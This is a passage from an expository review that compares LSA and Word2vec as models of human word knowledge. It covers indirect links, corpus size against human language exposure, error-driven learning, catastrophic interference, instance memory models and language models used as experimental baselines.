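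This failure comes as much from the way researchers compare vectors as from the vectors themselves. Because it affects LSA and Word2vec alike, it isn't evidence for one over the other, but it does show that cosines from either model can't fully account for association.

### From vectors to a network

Kajić and Eliasmith, in *Evaluating the psychological plausibility of word2vec and GloVe distributional semantic models*, compared the overall shape of people's associations with that of the vectors. They joined two words whenever their cosine passed a threshold, which they set so that words had about as many links on average as in the association data (roughly 22):

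| | People's associations | Word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps between two words | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Most steps between any two connected words | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Clustering (how often a word's neighbours are neighbours of each other) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

In all three networks, most words have few links, yet a short path joins almost any two. The vectors produce tighter clusters and longer routes between them, as one would expect if cosines miss links such as those from *belt* to both *asteroid* and *buckle*. However, a network's shape doesn't depend on which words it links. Shuffling the words among the positions in the Word2vec network would make the links nonsense but leave every figure in its column unchanged. Similar shapes are therefore weak evidence that a model resembles human memory.

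Rotaru, Vigliocco and Frank (2018), in *Modeling the Structure and Dynamics of Semantic Processing*, used networks of this kind to predict behaviour. Unusually, they trained LSA and newer methods on the same text, 87 million words of written British English. They made networks from the cosines of LSA, GloVe and continuous bag-of-words vectors, setting negative cosines to zero, and let activation spread from one word to the rest. At each step, a word kept a third of its activation and passed the rest to its neighbours in proportion to their cosines with it.

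Suppose *lion* is similar only to *tiger*, and *tiger* is equally similar to *lion* and *stripes*, which has no other neighbours. If all the activation starts at *lion*, it spreads like this:

| | *lion* | *tiger* | *stripes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| After two steps | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 |

When activation spreads from *lion*, *stripes* becomes active even though the cosine between the two words is zero. For tasks with single words, such as lexical decision, Rotaru and colleagues counted how many words had each level of activation after each step and used these counts as predictors. They did the same with the original cosines for comparison. Spreading activation improved predictions of response times, ratings of how concrete or imaginable a word is, and similarity ratings.

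The improvement required no change to the vectors and no new text. A model may therefore fit poorly because it uses its vectors in the wrong way, even if they contain the right information. As with Mao's network, indirect links in behaviour may come from retrieval alone.

### How much text a person gets

Wingfield and Connell estimate that an adult meets about 21 million words a year, made up of 11.7 million from conversation, 2.7 million from two hours of television a day and 6.6 million from an hour's reading a day. Starting at the age of five, that adds up to 315 million words by the age of 20 and 1.15 billion by 60. The child in Landauer and Dumais's calculation reads about 1.3 million words a year. At these rates, the usual corpora would take this long to get through:

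| Corpus | Words | Child's reading alone | Adult's reading, talk and television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer and Dumais's encyclopedia | 4.6 million | 4 years | 3 months |
| TASA | 11 million | 9 years | 6 months |
| British National Corpus | 100 million | 78 years | 5 years |
| Mandera and colleagues' subtitles | 385 million | 300 years | 18 years |
| Web pages | 2 billion | 1,600 years | 95 years |
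| Google News, used for Word2vec | 100 billion | 78,000 years | 4,800 years |

Wingfield and Connell consider a corpus of tens of millions of words too small to represent an adult's experience, and one of tens of billions too large. But TASA is about the right size for the schoolchildren in Landauer and Dumais's theory, which makes LSA's priming result more impressive than it first looks. Trained on 11 million words, LSA added 5.0 percentage points to the explained variance in lexical decision, while the best model, trained on 385 million, added 6.8. Mandera and colleagues suggest that schoolbooks like those in TASA may be a good source because most students have read them.

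Training on more text can even make a model less like people. In Mandera and colleagues' study, models trained on subtitles often predicted priming better than models trained on five times as many words from the web, though the web-trained models did better on the TOEFL test. The nearest neighbours of *elephant* illustrate why. With subtitles alone they were *giraffe*, *tusk*, *zoo* and *hippo*. With the web pages added they were *howdah* (a seat on an elephant's back), *tusked*, *rhinoceros* and *mahout* (an elephant driver). Two of the three researchers say they had to look up *howdah* and *mahout*. A model that represents such words well will do well on a hard vocabulary test, but it isn't a good model of the average student. Mandera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its style.

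Extra text also helps some methods more than others. Nematzadeh and colleagues compared models trained on TASA with models trained on Wikipedia, which had nearly 500 times as many words. With the larger corpus, skip-gram's correlation with free association hardly changed, but the median rank that continuous bag-of-words gave to people's most common response improved from 48 to 23.

Skip-gram's good result on TASA is compatible with the finding by Altszyler and colleagues that LSA does better than Word2vec on small and medium-sized corpora. Nematzadeh and colleagues did not train LSA, which could have done better than skip-gram on TASA. Also, the deletion experiment used rare words, whereas free association mostly involves common ones, which appear often enough even in a small corpus for skip-gram to learn them.

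## What a model of human word knowledge has to get right

Altszyler and colleagues deleted documents to study two algorithms, but they also presented the result as a point about cognitive modelling. Moving from algorithms to people takes an argument that researchers seldom set out in full:

1. What people know about words depends partly on indirect links.
2. A method can explain that knowledge only if it draws on the same statistics.
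3. Word2vec draws on indirect links and LSA does not.
4. So Word2vec is a cognitive model of word knowledge and LSA is not.

If all the premises are true, they rule out LSA, but they don't establish that Word2vec is a good model of human word knowledge. A method could use indirect links and still be wrong about that knowledge in every other respect.

The evidence about people is also limited. Adults link invented words that share a neighbour, but hardly any experiment has tested whether a text improves people's knowledge of words it doesn't contain. Landauer and Dumais expected direct evidence to be hard to get, because they thought each link constrains a word's meaning only slightly and the effect appears only when a great many links act together. Similarly, three beams joined by two bolts swing freely until a third bolt closes the triangle and fixes every angle. They concluded that an experiment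 could prove that people use such a constraint, but not that people don't.

That is a fair warning about small laboratory languages, but it risks circularity. If the main reason to think people use indirect links is that LSA uses them and fits human data well, then their use can't count as further evidence for LSA.

Whether the premise about the two methods is true depends on LSA's number of dimensions and on which text one removes, because both affect LSA's use of indirect links. The premise about explanation depends on what one wants from a model.

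### What makes a model cognitive

Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, argue that a theory is cognitive because of what it is meant to explain, whether or not it is right. LSA came with a theory of how people acquire word meanings. If people learn through indirect links and LSA doesn't, LSA is still a cognitive model, but it is wrong on that point. The classification matters because a false model can be partly right and can be repaired.

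Günther and colleagues looked at how the 1,000 most cited articles that refer to Landauer and Dumais's paper describe models of this kind. Some treat the cosine as a measure of how often two words occur together, but words that never occur together can have a cosine close to 1, as *physician* and *doctor* do in Günther and colleagues' toy table. Others describe the cosine correctly but leave out the compression, which matters here because a model that only tabulates counts can't learn about a word from text that lacks it.

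Landauer and Dumais offered two readings of their result. The conservative reading is that LSA shows ordinary text contains much of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions. The radical reading is that people have a learning mechanism that works similarly to LSA. The vocabulary scores directly support the conservative reading, but they are not enough to establish the radical one.

### Four kinds of match

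A model can resemble people in at least four ways, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in another:

| Standard | What has to match | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Responses in tests and experiments | Answering every question when people miss a third of them |
| Same statistics | How the answers change when the text changes | Learning from text that teaches people nothing |
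| Same learning process | The steps of learning, including the effects of order | Losing a word's old meaning on learning a new one |
| Same input | The amount and kind of experience | Needing thousands of years of reading |

Günther and colleagues defend a version of the "same answers" standard. They think a general model of semantic memory should predict behaviour in many tasks, including ones it wasn't designed for, and should succeed where people do without far outdoing them. By this standard, the count-based model that answered every TOEFL question correctly is a worse model of college applicants than LSA, which got about as many right as they did. Mandera and colleagues remark that the top scorer would be the most plausible model only if one wanted to explain "scholastic over-achievement". They suggest that models should instead predict how many people choose each answer. The difficulty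 with the "same answers" standard is that models using different statistics often give much the same answers.

The "same statistics" standard is stricter because it concerns what would happen if the text were different. Landauer and Dumais defend a loose form of it that requires only roughly the same effect as an SVD. They compare this to modelling the senses with Fourier analysis, which splits a signal such as a sound into pure frequencies. The nervous system responds to the frequencies in its input, though nobody thinks it runs a computer's Fourier program. They place LSA at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves without specifying the steps or the machinery.

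The comparison with Fourier analysis is reasonable, but the evidence in the two cases is very different. Physiologists can play a pure tone and record which nerve fibres respond, whereas no one has yet changed what people read on a large scale to see whether their word knowledge shifts as LSA's does. Landauer and Dumais also list resemblances between LSA and the brain, such as one neuron exciting another roughly in proportion to a dot product. Word2vec uses dot products too, so this resemblance doesn't favour LSA.

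### The same input

Landauer and Dumais also argue for the "same input" standard, because weak constraints may have a visible effect only in a body of text as large as a person's own experience. Wingfield and Connell consider a model implausible if it can match people only after training on far more text than anyone meets in a lifetime. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, likewise think language models can reveal a lot about human knowledge if researchers build them within plausible limits.

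However, the right amount of text depends on whose word knowledge is being modelled. Wingfield and Connell estimate that a 20-year-old who watches three hours of television a day and never reads has met 237 million words, while a 60-year-old who reads for three hours a day and never watches television has met 1.73 billion. Finding text with the right content is also a problem. The British National Corpus covers a good range of English, but it is too small and only a tenth of it is speech. Web text is plentiful but unlike what most people hear and read.

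Günther and colleagues add that one corpus can't represent everybody. They describe a method by Brendan Johns and colleagues for choosing the documents that best predict the behaviour of a particular group. The documents chosen for younger people included far more young-adult books than those chosen for older people.

Researchers can train either algorithm on any corpus, so this standard distinguishes LSA from Word2vec only by how much text each needs. If Altszyler and colleagues are right that LSA does better on small and medium-sized corpora, the standard favours LSA.

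Text of any size leaves out what people see, touch and do. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) accepts that current models capture word similarity fairly well, but objects that they have too little connection with perception, action and the goals and beliefs that people use words to express. Günther and colleagues reply that the problem is the training data, not the algorithms. Landauer and Dumais had already suggested adding pictures with and without rabbits as extra columns in LSA's table, and later researchers built models that learn from images, sounds and smells. Wingfield and Connell argue instead that word statistics are one part of meaning and connect to another part that comes from the senses. Boleda regards the problem as unresolved. It is a serious objection to treating either LSA or Word2vec as a complete theory of meaning, but it applies equally to both.

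### Learning from errors

Mandera and colleagues favour prediction because of how it learns. They compare Word2vec with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which two psychologists proposed in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals:

ΔV = αβ (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link from a cue, such as a light, to an outcome, such as food. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and it represents the animal's prediction. λ is 1 if the food arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and α and β set the speed of learning. If αβ is 0.1, the first pairing of light and food raises V from 0 to 0.1. The next raises it by only 0.09, because the food is now slightly less surprising.

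Skip-gram's updates have a similar form. After a real pair, the context vector changes by η (1 − σ(c · w)) w, where 1 − σ(c · w) is again the outcome minus the prediction. Mandera and colleagues explain that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the same as a standard rule for training a network with one layer of connections. Backpropagation, which trains Word2vec, extends that rule to networks with more layers. Word2vec also learns from one pair at a time, whereas LSA needs the whole table before it can start.

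Günther and colleagues go too far when they call prediction-based models "mathematically equivalent" to learning models such as Rescorla and Wagner's. Mandera and colleagues say only that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is a special case of the general method, and Word2vec adds a hidden layer and a non-linear function.

The difference affects blocking, one of the rule's best-known predictions. Suppose an animal has learned that a light fully predicts food, and then a tone and the light come on together before the food. The rule adds up the cues that are present, so ΣV is already 1, the error is zero, and the animal learns nothing about the tone. Cues can compete in this way in continuous bag-of-words, which uses all the neighbours together as cues, but not in skip-gram, which uses a single word at each step. Continuous bag-of-words is therefore the better candidate if the model should resemble the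 Rescorla–Wagner rule.

Supporters of LSA can appeal to the same rule, since Landauer and Dumais compared their entropy weighting to it. They also described LSA as a network with a layer of words, a layer of passages and a few hundred nodes between them. Alternatively, they pictured each encounter pulling words slightly closer together, with the adjustment spreading through the rest of the space. They acknowledged that their program didn't work this way but thought the effects were much the same.

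Training in small steps can produce nearly the same vectors as decomposing a table, as the work on skip-gram's optimum shows, so a difference in procedure need not change what a model learns. Mandera and colleagues therefore suggest that the two kinds of model may be complementary, with count-based models describing what the mind computes and prediction-based models describing how it does so. They call Word2vec's connection to psychological principles loose and don't claim that the model is realistic in detail.

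### When later text erases earlier learning

Learning in small steps has a drawback called catastrophic interference, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it learns something new. Dachapally and Jones, in *Catastrophic Interference in Neural Embedding Models*, first tested Word2vec for it. Mannering and Jones (2019), in *Insulating Distributional Semantic Models from Catastrophic Interference*, repeated the tests and looked for a solution.

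Mannering and Jones generated 8,000 short sentences in which *bass* was a fish half the time ("man catch bass") and a guitar the other half ("woman play bass"). They measured the cosine of *bass* with *trout*, which had only the fish meaning, and with *acoustic*, which had only the guitar meaning. When the sentences came in random order, *bass* was about equally close to both words. When all the sentences for one meaning came first, *bass* ended up closer to the word with the meaning that came last. This happened even when the earlier meaning had 4,000 sentences and the later one had 1,332.

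The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same weakness. Suppose *bass* is the cue and αβ is 0.1. If 60 sentences about fish come before 20 about guitars, the link to fish ends at 0.12 and the link to guitars at 0.88. With the sentences in random order, the links would average about 0.75 and 0.25. Each new sentence shrinks the influence of all the earlier ones by a tenth, so recent sentences count far more than old ones.

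Mannering and Jones found the same pattern with 14 ambiguous words in TASA. One was *gum*, which in that corpus means the sweet about five times as often as the tissue around the teeth. They then tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the connections that mattered most for earlier learning. It had almost no effect, however strong the penalty. They suspect that the method protects a network's final predictions, whereas the meaning of *bass* is in its internal vectors.

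A simpler kind of model avoided the problem. It gives every word a fixed random vector and represents each word as the sum of its neighbours' random vectors. A sum is the same in any order, so the model can't overwrite anything. LSA wasn't part of the comparison, but it must avoid the problem too, because an SVD doesn't depend on the order of the columns.

The training order in these tests was extreme, and the networks differed in some details from standard Word2vec. People usually meet the meanings of a word mixed together. Even a child who knows about chewing gum for years before hearing of gum disease doesn't then forget the earlier meaning. But people do change what they mean by a word over time. Günther and colleagues give *cloud* and *phone* as words whose meanings have probably shifted over twenty years. A model in which order makes no difference can't explain why newer uses come to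 dominate. Word2vec seems too sensitive to order, and LSA not sensitive enough.

Learning one passage at a time also restricts indirect learning. Skip-gram changes a word's target vector only when that word is in the middle of the window. If *microprocessor* and *quantum* never appear again, no later text about computers and science can change the cosine between their target vectors. Earlier text can affect it, because it trains the context vectors that help update the target vector for *microprocessor* when the word does appear. Landauer and Dumais predicted that a schoolchild who reads for another year without meeting a certain word will still come to know it better. If a skip-gram model were trained on the same text once, in order, the word's target vector would not change during that year.

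Repeated passes remove this restriction because they train the model on each word again, but people don't reread everything they read. Word2vec looks plausible as a learner because it can process text as it comes, but processing text this way also limits the indirect learning for which Altszyler and colleagues praised it.

Rerunning LSA lets later text change every word's vector, but it requires keeping the full table of counts, which, as Günther and colleagues point out, defeats the purpose of compressing it. Another method needs less computation and adds new documents to an existing LSA space, but it leaves the old word vectors unchanged.

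### Learning from words that don't appear

The debate about indirect links may also have overlooked statistics about which words do not occur together. *The Role of Negative Information in Distributional Semantic Learning*, a 2019 paper by Johns, Mewhort and Jones, points out that earlier models such as LSA learned only from words that occur together. Word2vec also learns from words that do not, through negative sampling.

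Suppose two word pairs never occur in a corpus. The words in one pair are common and would co-occur 50 times by chance, while the words in the other are rare and would co-occur 0.01 times. A table of co-occurrence counts has a zero for both pairs. With five noise words per real pair, skip-gram trains on the common pair as a negative example about 250 times and on the rare pair almost never, so it pushes only the common words apart. It therefore treats an absence as informative when the words had a good chance of co-occurring. That chance depends on word frequencies across the whole corpus, so skip-gram is using a corpus-wide statistic, though not one that involves long chains of co-occurrence.

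Johns, Mewhort and Jones found that count-based models can also benefit from this negative information, through a transformation of the counts that has no settings to tune, so the benefit doesn't come from prediction. Consistent with this, Karkada and colleagues found that an SVD-like method came close to skip-gram on analogies once its table kept negative associations.

A high score for skip-gram is therefore weak evidence that people learn by predicting words. It is also weak evidence that they use indirect links, since the score might come from learning which words don't occur together. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does imply that animals learn from absence, because the link between a cue and an outcome weakens when the cue appears without the expected outcome. But neither this rule nor experiments on shared neighbours can settle whether people learn word meanings from the words that don't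 turn up.

### Links that form at recall

LSA and Word2vec both summarise a word's history of use in one vector. Jones (2018), in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, notes that almost all models of this type do so, whereas researchers who study how people categorise things have come to favour models that store individual examples. *An Instance Theory of Semantic Memory*, by Jamieson and colleagues, applies that idea to words. Johns, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Instance memory models as a general computational framework for exploring language processing*, extend the case for such models to language more generally.

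In a simple version, the model stores every passage separately, as the sum of fixed random vectors for its words. To recall what a word means, it compares the word's vector with every memory. It then adds the memories together, weighted according to their similarity to that vector, and the result serves as the word's meaning on that occasion. Adding *guitar* to the cue can bring back different memories of *bass*, so new meanings don't overwrite old ones.

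The chain from *microprocessor* to *quantum* shows what happens to indirect links. Suppose the model has three memories, *microprocessor* with *computer*, *computer* with *science*, and *science* with *quantum*. Treat the random vectors as being at right angles, and let each memory respond with the cube of its cosine with the cue. After one round of recall, *microprocessor* and *science* have a cosine of 0.29 because both bring back *computer*, but *microprocessor* and *quantum* have nothing in common. If the mixture from the first round then serves as the cue for another, the results for *microprocessor* and *quantum* are:

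| Memories of *computer* with *science* | Cosine after one round | Cosine after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 |

As in Mao's network, text about computers and science changes what the model can recall about *microprocessor* without changing anything stored about that word. This happens no matter when the model receives the text.

Whether this counts as indirect learning depends on whether knowledge means what a person has stored or what they can work out from it. Landauer and Dumais measured schoolchildren's knowledge by their answers to vocabulary questions, and an instance model could produce the improvement they described. So reading text that lacks a word could help people answer questions about that word even if they never revise a stored meaning.

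Instance models are demanding in another way because they require people to keep some trace of an enormous number of passages. Their defenders accept something close to a learner who stores all the raw data, an idea that critics of LSA object to. They can point to the success of stored examples in explaining how people form categories.

### Using models as a baseline

A model can be useful to psychologists even if it doesn't resemble the mind. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) propose using language models as a control in experiments, to estimate how much of a result word statistics alone could explain. A large language model gives a probability for each word in its context, such as the probability of *sugar* after *cream and*. People tend to read improbable words more slowly, so two sets of sentences can differ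 in reading time because their words differ in probability, rather than because of what the experimenter meant to study.

Suppose people read *kick* faster after a sentence about feet, and a researcher concludes that they understand the word by mentally simulating the movement. *Kick* is also more probable after such a sentence. If the model's probabilities account for the whole effect, the experiment gives no particular support to simulation. If an effect remains after controlling for them, something besides probability may contribute to it. In the case studies that Trott and colleagues review, controlling for probability sometimes barely changes the conclusion and sometimes eliminates the effect.

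A successful baseline shows that the information is in the text, which is close to Landauer and Dumais's conservative reading of LSA. It doesn't show that people use the statistics in question. If the model was trained on thousands of times as much language as any person encounters, its success may not even show that a person could extract the same information from a lifetime of language. Trott and colleagues also report that word probabilities underestimate how hard people find some complex sentences, and that researchers disagree about whether models that predict words better also predict reading times better.

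The best baseline may not be the best cognitive model. A baseline should extract as much information from the text as possible, because an experimenter could mistake anything it misses for an effect of perception or innate knowledge. LSA and Word2vec are weak baselines by this measure, since they ignore most of the information in word order. A cognitive model should make the mistakes people make and learn no more from a passage than they do.
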